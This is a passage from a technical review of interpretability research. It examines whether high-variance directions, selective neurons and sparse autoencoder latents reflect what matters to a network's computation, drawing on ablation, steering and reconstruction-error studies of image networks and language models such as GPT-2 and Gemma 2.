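| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 nats |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 nats |

Salfati gives no perplexity for the top two dimensions alone, but the top eight, which include them, are close to useless. The result for 256 dimensions is more surprising, because discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the model's perplexity.

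The evaluation used only 16 text samples, though effects this large don't need many. A bigger limitation is that Salfati projected the activations in six blocks, so the damage could accumulate across them. The experiment also tests only half of the claim in the title. It shows that hundreds of low-variance directions together matter a great deal, but showing that the high-variance directions matter little would require intervening on those.

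*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested directions both by removing them and by pushing activations along them. Keeping only the top 32 directions in GPT-2's final layer raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Pushing activations along the eight directions of highest variance moved the output by 0.12 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions. Directions chosen for high curvature moved it strongly. Across six models from three families, good prediction required many dimensions, with no natural cutoff. These results suggest that curvature varies enough between directions to make variance an unreliable way to rank their importance. A direction with low sensitivity may still be important, though, because its variance may be hundreds of times larger than that of the others.

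Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity, much like the estimate above, and measured sensitivity by adding a little random noise along each principal component. The effect on the model's predictions was about the same for all 768 components. Salfati concludes from this that importance is spread broadly, but uniform sensitivity would imply the opposite, because importance would then be exactly as concentrated as variance.

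The projection results are hard to reconcile with uniform sensitivity. If removing the last 0.1 percent of variance raises the loss by 1.1 nats, and all variance matters equally, removing all of it should raise the loss by about 1,100 nats. But a model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats. The likely explanation is that the effect of tiny amounts of noise doesn't predict the effect of large changes. The loss can't keep rising quadratically along the directions with enormous variance.

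Salfati also compared high-variance directions with predictive ones in Mistral 7B, a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The 128 directions of highest variance after block 15 overlapped by 4 percent with the 128 directions that best predicted the output of the last block. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 3 percent, so variance was almost no guide to which directions were predictive. However, the predictive directions were selected with canonical correlation analysis, which largely ignores how strong a signal is and can choose a tiny signal because it predicts another tiny signal. A direction can also score well just because the residual stream carries it forward unchanged, whether or not it affects the next token.

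There is some evidence that models favour their high-variance directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much the blocks of a language model amplify or shrink about 1,000 directions. The blocks tended to amplify higher-variance directions more, or shrink them less, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88. At block 22, principal components and directions that represented concepts shrank only slightly, while random directions shrank about four times as much. If later blocks preserve a signal, that is a reason to think it has a use, but the study didn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on each direction.

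### Networks that compute equally important features

Nobody knows in advance how much each feature of a language model ought to matter. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks they had designed. Each network had to compute several independent features of its input and give each one as a separate output, so every feature had the same role. In most experiments, the networks computed all the features almost perfectly, even on new inputs.

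The researchers then measured each feature's share of the variance in the network's activations. They used linear regression to predict the whole activation vector from the value of one feature, and checked the prediction on new inputs. The feature's share was 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by this prediction. Because the features were statistically independent, their shares didn't overlap.

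The simplest network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with four hidden layers, which received a list of zeros and ones. It had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The researchers examined the last hidden layer. In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in that layer's activity and the hard feature about 5 percent. The network got both answers right every time.

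The hard feature was weak but fully functional. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the average activation when it was present and when it was absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. This let them flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, so the output weights must amplify its direction more. This matches the worked example, with the easy feature as A and the hard one as B, except that here the two are equally important.

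### Where the imbalance comes from

This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Even before the network was trained, a simple classifier could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98 percent accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. When a network was trained on the hard feature first and the easy one was added later, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

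The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or "X without Y" with "Y without X". Each method leaves different intermediate signals in the activations, which a regression on the final answer misses. The researchers therefore repeated the regression using every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained when the network was trained on both features at once, but it disappeared, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard feature first.

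How often a feature occurs also affects its share of the variance. The researchers trained MLPs on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50 percent of the examples and the other in 10 percent. The rarer features had smaller shares, even though the networks learned them perfectly too. The researchers point out that common features receive more training updates, but some of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs and shifts the average activation by a vector $d$, it contributes $p(1-p)\|d\|^2$ to the variance. For the same shift, a feature present 10 percent of the time contributes $0.09\|d\|^2$, compared with $0.25\|d\|^2$ for one present half the time.

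If a feature adds a vector $d$ to the activations once in a million tokens, it contributes about a millionth of $\|d\|^2$ to their variance. Ablating the feature also does little damage on average because it is so rare, so its low variance correctly reflects its low average importance. A researcher who cares what the model does on that one token needs a different measure.

The pattern changes with architecture and task, as the networks below show. The transformers had four encoder layers to read the input and four decoder layers to produce the answers one after another.

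| Network | What it had to report | What had the larger share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, strings of 40 letters | Eight letter patterns of varying difficulty | In the decoder, simpler patterns and answers that came earlier |
| Transformer, nested brackets | Bracket types, nesting depth and other structure | In the encoder, nesting depth; in the decoder, the type of the first bracket |
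| Transformer, simple English sentences | Nouns, tense, tone and sentence structure | In the encoder, sentence structure; in the decoder, which nouns appeared |
| Image network without residual connections | Colour, texture and shape of one object | Colour |
| ResNet-18, an image network with residual connections | Colour, texture and shape of one object | Shape |

The last row is an exception to the rule that easy features dominate. The ResNet learned colour first and shape last, yet shape had the larger share. When the researchers added two more objects to each picture and limited every answer to two options, the ResNet favoured colour and texture over shape. In the English task, the number of possible answers seemed to matter, since identifying a noun took up more variance than deciding whether it was singular or plural.

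The gap also grew with the depth of the MLPs, but their width had little effect. Training with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and the Adam optimizer could give the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training, though this reversal did not occur in the transformers tested with dropout. These differences rule out a simple correction, such as increasing the measured strength of every complex feature by a fixed amount. To apply any correction, a researcher would first have to know which features the network computes, which is what interpretability research is trying to find out.

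### What PCA, regression and similarity analysis miss

This imbalance affects PCA most directly because PCA ranks directions by variance alone. In the MLP, a plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard one. Those two components were enough for the network to classify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Each additional easy feature pushed the hard one about one component further down the ranking. In a model that computes thousands of features, an important one could rank very low.

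The bias also affects single neurons. Lampinen and colleagues found that the hard feature was concentrated in fewer neurons than the easy one, which should make it easier to locate, but most of those neurons still responded more strongly to the easy feature. A researcher who labels each neuron by the feature that influences it most would label them "easy", and one who excludes neurons with mixed responses would miss them.

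A similar problem arises when researchers use regression to predict one system's activity from another's, as neuroscientists do when they compare AI models with brains. A model that captured only the easy feature could predict over half of the MLP's variance, while one that captured only the hard feature could predict about 5 percent, even though it computes just as many of the MLP's answers.

Representational similarity analysis compares systems more indirectly. For each system, researchers calculate how far apart its activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether pairs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other. In the MLP, inputs that differ in the easy feature are much farther apart than those that differ only in the hard one, so the distances mostly reflect the easy feature. In the 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues, a network that computed both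 features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks that computed several hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs.

If researchers ignored variance and treated all directions equally, they would introduce another large bias. The MLP's last hidden layer has 64 neurons, but its two outputs depend on only two directions in that 64-dimensional space. The other 62 directions have no effect on the outputs, but equal treatment would give each of them the same weight as the hard feature.

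Causal experiments help, but only with the components that researchers decide to test. If researchers use PCA or regression to choose their targets, they may confirm that the easy feature affects the output and never intervene on the hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another's contribution, so that the first looks like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour, which in the MLP would show that the easy feature leaves half of the answers unexplained. They also warn of a streetlight effect, in which a field studies the signals that are easiest to detect. The problem gets worse if those signals are also the easiest to interpret.

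### Computing with encrypted numbers

In the MLP, a researcher who knew about the hard feature could find it with a linear regression. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that computation doesn't require features to be even this easy to find. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches what the same step would have produced on the original data.

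A scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 does this with whole numbers. In a miniature version, the secret key is 101. Encrypting a 0 or a 1 means adding it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. A 1 might become 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714, and a 0 might become 4 × 101 + 10 + 0 = 414. Decrypting a number means dividing it by 101 and checking the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

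Now add the encrypted numbers. The sum is 1,128, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101. That is odd, so the answer is 1, and exactly one of the original bits was indeed 1. Their product is 295,596, which leaves a remainder of 70. That is even, so the answer is 0, and the two bits were indeed not both 1. Together with the constant 1, these two operations are enough to build any computation on bits. (The small even numbers grow at every step, so practical schemes need much larger keys and a way to keep that growth in check.)

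Almost all of the size of 714 and 414 comes from the random multiples of 101, which contain no information about the bits. Each bit is encoded in whether the small remainder after dividing by 101 is odd or even, and someone without the key would have no reason to look there. A large sample of such numbers would vary widely, but nearly all of that variance would be unrelated to the bits.

Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute reliably without any representation that standard methods can read, but it isn't evidence that neural networks do anything similar. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push brains and neural networks towards more readable representations.

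### A guarantee about the most active latents

Researchers who use SAEs often read only the latents with the highest activations on a token. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) offer a formal check of how stable that selection is. They take a sentence and its paraphrases, record the model's activations at one word, and find the smallest box that contains them all. They then calculate the lowest and highest scores each latent could have within the box. A latent among the top $K$ is certain to stay there if fewer than $K$ others can reach its lowest score.

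Suppose $K$ is 2 and three latents have scores between 9 and 11, between 5 and 8, and between 4 and 6. The first is guaranteed a place in the top two because neither of the others can reach 9. The second currently ranks second, but its place isn't guaranteed because both of the others can reach 5, its lowest possible score.

Even after Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 to be more stable, this test guaranteed that only two or three of the top 20 latents would stay in the top 20. The test is cautious because it uses the worst case for each latent separately, and those worst cases may never occur together. But direct searches of the box also found large changes. With paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym, the worst case found for GPT-2's original SAEs kept about 11 of the top 20 latents, averaged over layers. With full rephrasings, it kept fewer than five.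 GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, keeping about 18 with synonyms and 14 with full rephrasings.

The worst point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. Some of the instability also comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the single-synonym paraphrases. The theorem is about which latents remain at the top, so it doesn't address whether those latents matter most, and the paper has no general result about which components to study. Ladner and Althoff do note that an SAE or transcoder could imitate the model accurately and still have no latent for some unsafe feature.

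### From constructed networks to language models

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention supports claims about the conditions researchers tested, and that applying those claims elsewhere requires assumptions about what stays the same. Very little stays the same between an MLP with two outputs and a large language model. Lampinen and colleagues themselves point out that their networks were tiny, their data were artificial, and their features didn't change meaning with context. Their regressions could also miss features that a network stored in superposition with irrelevant inputs.

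The constructed tasks were also artificial in giving every feature the same weight. In a language model, some features affect far more predictions than others. When the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition had too little space for every feature, training kept the most important ones. If language models also give stronger signals to more useful features, variance will be a better guide to importance in them than it was in the MLP. In a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, Thomas Fel and colleagues found something similar in image networks trained on ordinary photographs. Simpler features tended to be more important to the networks' decisions, although complex ones still contributed.

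However, there is reason to think the bias towards easy features survives in larger models. It was larger in deeper networks, and it appeared in MLPs, transformers and some image networks. The reversal with dropout occurred only at the very end of training. Developers usually stop training large models before that point, so Lampinen and colleagues expect those models to resemble the earlier stage, when easy features still dominated.

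The constructed networks are counterexamples to the general rule that a stronger signal is more important, but they can't show how often the rule fails in a language model. The GPT-2 experiments show that weak directions are collectively essential in a real language model. But they remove hundreds of directions at once, so they don't identify any particular weak feature that matters more than a strong one.

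## Ablation experiments on selective neurons

Researchers can test whether the components they like to study matter more than the ones they skip. They rank neurons by a property that makes them attractive to study, then check whether ablating the higher-ranked ones does more damage. Between 2018 and 2023 they did this mostly with image classifiers and small language models. They usually ranked neurons by class selectivity, a neuron's preference for one category of input.

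### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed their measure from neuroscience. They calculated a neuron's average activation for each class of image, then compared the highest of these averages, $\mu_{max}$, with the mean activation across all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

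If a neuron's activation averages 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on everything else, its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A neuron with the same average for every class has a selectivity of 0, and one that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. Selectivity depends only on the ratio between the two averages, so a neuron that averages 0.009 and 0.001 also has a selectivity of 0.8.

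The index undervalues neurons that respond to several classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a neuron outputs 1 for five of them and 0 for the rest. Its average output over the nine classes other than its "preferred" one is 4/9, so it scores only 0.38, even though its output always rules out half the classes. A neuron that outputs 1 for just one class gets a perfect score of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits of information about the class, compared with 1 bit for the first neuron. Morcos and colleagues knew about this problem and repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

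### A weak or absent link to importance

Morcos and colleagues studied an MLP that recognised handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and they treated all the outputs of one filter as a single unit. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose on test images. They used zero because replacing activations with their mean did more damage in these networks.

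In the MLP, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

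The researchers also ran cumulative ablations, removing more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. This suggests that networks that generalise well depend less on any one unit. But because the order was random, these ablations don't compare selective units with unselective ones.

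Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report that one of the best predictors of a convolutional unit's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which suggests that the strength of its output matters. If selectivity doesn't predict importance, then at least in image classifiers, researchers had better grounds for studying units with large weights than selective ones.

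### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. That leaves open whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding the average selectivity index to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

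A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. They left out the output layer, which must be selective because each of its neurons stands for a class. The table gives their main results. ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, and Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
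| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.57% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | About the same as with no penalty |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | About 2% lower |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Reduced by a factor of 10 | About 1% lower |

Even the smallest tested reward for selectivity significantly reduced ResNet-18's accuracy, and a strong one brought it down to about 25 percent.

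A network could avoid the penalty by moving its class preferences from single neurons to directions that combine several neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network hadn't simply moved its selectivity into them. But the best combinations were always more selective than the single neurons, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty barely affected them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against studying selective neurons than against studying selective directions, as users of SAEs do.

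The penalty experiment also answers a slightly different question from the ablations. A network trained with the penalty can learn another solution from the start, so its success shows that selective neurons are largely unnecessary, but an ordinary network might still depend on the ones it has learned.

### Why other ablation studies disagreed

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that whether selective neurons matter more for classification can depend on whether researchers compare neurons within a layer or across the whole network. They trained small, fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, ranked the neurons by selectivity and by mutual information with the class, and removed them cumulatively in the order of each ranking.

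When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a digit-classification network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer, where they detected general patterns that the second layer depended on. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or selective neurons usually did the most damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

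Amjad and colleagues think this resolves the conflict with the 2018 results, but it can't be the whole explanation because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately. They found a negative link between selectivity and importance in early layers and none in later ones. One difference is that their convolutional networks used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. In Amjad and colleagues' networks, the link was weak when they used this technique.

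Some of the positive link may also be trivial, because a neuron that is never active has no selectivity and removing it does no harm. Any ranking that puts these dead neurons last will therefore look fairly successful. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing them made classification impossible, while removing all the others had almost no effect.

Another difference is that Morcos and colleagues compared each neuron's selectivity with the effect of ablating it alone, an effect that redundancy can distort. Suppose a network recognises cats with two identical, highly selective neurons, A and B, and either one is enough. A third neuron, C, detects edges in all kinds of images and has no duplicate. Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, whereas ablating C does some damage, so the unselective neuron looks more important. But ablating A and B together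 stops the network from recognising cats.

The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network behaved like this on a larger scale. One hundred of its neurons were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. Later layers tend to be both more selective and more redundant, so single ablations will tend to make selective neurons look unimportant. (Attention heads in language models can also compensate for one another after an ablation.)

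### Damage hidden in an average

Overall accuracy can hide large effects on a single class. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolei Zhou and others on AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each class, Zhou's team removed the ten most informative units in one layer, and the probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40 percent on average. Overall accuracy hardly changed when they removed single units, partly because the network got better at some other classes. Even without such gains, losing 40 percentage points of accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes would lower overall accuracy by only 0.04 points.

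Researchers can instead measure how much each ablation harms the class it affects most. In their review, Barrett and colleagues cite Zhou's team for this measure and report that it had a statistically significant but weak correlation with selectivity, about −0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

Munigety found the same pattern in a language model by removing name-selective latents from GPT-2 small. Removing one of them hurt performance when the name it selects for was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden most of the effect.

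Early studies of language networks also disagreed. Fahim Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by how much weight a simple classifier gave them when predicting linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Ablating the top-ranked neurons harmed tagging of parts of speech and meanings more than ablating the lowest-ranked ones. Some of this difference is expected because the ranking and the test concerned the same kind of property. Leavitt and Morcos recount that when Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest ablated a famous neuron that tracks whether a product review is positive, it had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

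### Selective neurons early in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks learn selective neurons if they don't need them. They followed a 50-layer network throughout its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones.

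In most of the early and middle layers, ablating the most selective units did more damage during those first epochs than it did later, but ablating random units did even more damage at every stage. The selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers.

The researchers then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the early and middle layers. The network was significantly less accurate if the penalty began at the start of training, but did almost as well as one trained without it if the penalty began after one epoch or later. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from a brief period when they were useful. A strong penalty at the start could also disrupt training in other ways, though milder penalties did less harm or none. Either way, a researcher who studies the finished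 network could find these neurons easy to describe and wrongly assume that the network still depends on them.

### Newer tests on language models

These image classifiers had a fixed list of classes, and most were tiny by current standards. In language models, the corresponding question is whether easy-to-explain neurons or latents have larger effects than hard-to-explain ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing this.

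*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares neurons that respond to one meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "match", with neurons that respond to the word whatever it means. In models with up to 345 million parameters, mean-ablating a group of the meaning-selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating a similar group of the others or a random group. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. The absolute effects were tiny in both size ranges, as one would expect from ablating about 50 neurons out of thousands.

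*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports very specific effects in six models. Ablating neurons selected on one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4 percent and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. But the researchers chose these neurons by their estimated effect on the output, not by what activated them or how easy they were to explain. The result shows that specialised neurons exist, but not whether someone reading top-activating examples would have picked the same ones.

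Guo, Li and Chen (2026) directly compared these two ways of choosing in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They studied SAEs for four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. For each task, they selected up to ten latents whose activations were statistically associated with the model's answer, and another set whose removal they predicted would have the largest effect, based on the model's gradients. A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each activation, so it predicts the effect of a small change. In every model and on every task, ablating the gradient-selected latents had a larger average effect on new prompts than ablating those selected by correlation.

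One example used the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A more elaborate statistical method ranked one latent first, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this removal changed the activations only a quarter as much.

Across all four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97 percent of cases where the ablation had any effect. A linear prediction based on past associations was right in only 17 to 35 percent. This is worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the linear method often predicted zero for latents that were active only at earlier tokens. The gradient had an obvious advantage because it approximates an ablation's effect, so the more useful result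 is how poorly correlation worked as a substitute.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured ease of explanation directly and compared it with usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. The interpretability score measured how well a language model's explanations of the SAE's latents predicted when those latents were active. The steering score measured how well adding a latent's direction to the activations moved the model's text towards that latent's concept. The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one would also be better at steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation disappeared when they considered only latents that strongly affected the model's next-token probabilities.

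This is evidence that explanation scores are a poor guide to influence, but it compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the easily explained latents within one SAE have weaker effects. Steering also measures the effect of artificially strengthening a latent's direction, which can differ from what the latent does in normal use. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take a random sample of latents from one SAE, score their explanations, and ablate each latent on text where it is active.

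Ablating a latent can have no effect even when the latent's direction matches a feature's almost perfectly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE latents to 22 known features by comparing their directions. Better matches generally had more specific ablation effects (correlation 0.657). But one latent in a deliberately degraded SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature and was never active when the feature was present, so ablating it changed nothing. The better SAE had two such latents, both with a similarity above 0.9999.

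### Neurons may be the wrong unit

All the neuron experiments are based on the assumption that a neuron is a sensible thing to remove. If a network represents curves as a direction across fifty neurons, ablating any one of them removes only a small part of the signal and may damage other features that share the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos propose a test for this. Researchers would ablate neurons selective for curves, then separately remove a direction that represents curves across many neurons, and compare the loss of accuracy on round objects. If removing the direction reduced accuracy more, the network would be relying more on the distributed representation.

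Ablating neurons one at a time also misses what they do together. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two neurons that each output 0 or 1 at random, where the correct class is 1 if exactly one of them is on. Neither neuron alone provides any information about the class, so both look unselective, but together they determine it. The effect of an ablation can also be spread over many latents, each moving too little to detect. For this reason, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of sentiment in one language model, warns that finding no effect from an ablation doesn't show that no latent carries the signal.

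In a large language model, the effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored each neuron's importance for reasoning on two separate halves of a dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.059 for single neurons, compared with 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. By the usual correction for noisy measurements, even a property that perfectly tracked single neurons' true importance would correlate with either half's scores at only about 0.24, the square root of 0.059. A weak correlation between selectivity and single-neuron importance would therefore be hard to interpret in such a model.

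The same study found that the effects of ablating neurons individually didn't add up to the effect of ablating them together. It ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' individual effects. In 90 percent of the groups, the two had opposite signs, and the group's effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum.

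## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right unit often study the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. But the few latents an SAE keeps almost never add up to the whole activation. Researchers call the missing part "dark matter". They also use the phrase for features so rare that no SAE has found them yet.

### Features too rare to find

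In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah of Anthropic discussed an SAE that had found 13 million features in the company's model Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a similar gap. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 percent of them.

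Neither example proves that the missing features exist. A model might answer a question about a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, without a separate feature for the shop. Olah presented the idea as a possibility, and added that rare features matter less because they seldom come up.

If rare features exist, they are hard to learn. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens would appear only about 50 times in 500 million tokens, a typical amount of text for training one SAE. Missing one such feature adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, but missing many could add a lot. If a model had 100 million of them, about ten would be active on a typical token, and an SAE with a million latents could represent at most 1 percent of them.

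### An error that wider SAEs don't remove

Gao and colleagues measured how the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) falls as an SAE gets more latents. A simple power law would fall towards zero, but they got a much better fit by adding a constant:

$$\text{FVU} = A\,n^{-b} + e$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, and $A$, $b$ and $e$ depend on $k$, the number of latents active on each token. The paper's fitted formula for GPT-4 gives the values below. The largest SAE trained in the paper had 16 million latents, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

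| Latents | FVU with 32 active | FVU with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The constant alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The constant can't be a true limit. With enough latents, an SAE could have one pointing at every possible activation. Gao and colleagues note that such an SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it. The constant only describes how SAEs behave at sizes researchers can realistically train.

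Gao and colleagues suggest that the part of an SAE's error that stays constant as the SAE grows might come from unstructured noise in the activations. Shi and colleagues describe a test that supports this. With ten times as many latents, an SAE's error on pure random noise falls by only about 9 percent, compared with about 45 percent on activations from GPT-2 small. An error that shrinks so slowly would look constant over any practical range of sizes. Noise could therefore explain the constant, but so could anything else that SAEs compress equally poorly.

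GPT-4 uses some of the information that SAEs fail to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced its activations at one layer with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, its loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the increase in loss from the reconstructions with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well on this measure, and the same SAE recovers 98.2 percent of the loss.

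Variance explained can be similarly misleading. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, reports that SAEs with fixed sparsity can seem to explain more variance in larger models while preserving the models' behaviour less well. It attributes this to the greater variance of activations in larger models.

### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues found that much of the error can be predicted from the activation, so it is not pure noise. They tested 329 SAEs for three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), fitting linear regressions on 150,000 activations and checking them on another 97,000.

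The first regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation. It explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation between tokens ($R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95), but did less well in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse.

The second regression predicted the error vector itself. Its $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 percent and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. This $R^2$ is an average over the vector's coordinates, and Shi and colleagues point out that it weights all coordinates equally, regardless of their variance. It is therefore not the share of the total error that the regression predicts.

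Engels and colleagues call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \text{nonlinear error}$$

The matrix $B$ comes from the regression (which also has a constant term, left out here). They then measured how much of the activation's variance remains unexplained when the linear prediction is added to the reconstruction:

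$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \text{SAE}(x) + Bx\big)$$

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error hardly changed as the SAEs got wider, if the number of active latents stayed the same. Nearly all of the improvement from adding latents in those layers therefore came from reducing the linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

This let them divide the error into three parts. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, they fitted the total error as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. That is about 0.31 for an SAE with 16,384 latents. They report that this SAE's linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size, which gives the following rough breakdown.

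| Part of the error | Share of the activation's variance | As the SAE gets wider |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 0.12 | Shrinks towards zero |
| Other linear error | 0.03 | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | 0.16 | Stays |

"Absent features" refers to the part of the error that adding latents removes. The name is an interpretation, because Engels and colleagues infer that the new latents remove this error by learning new features.

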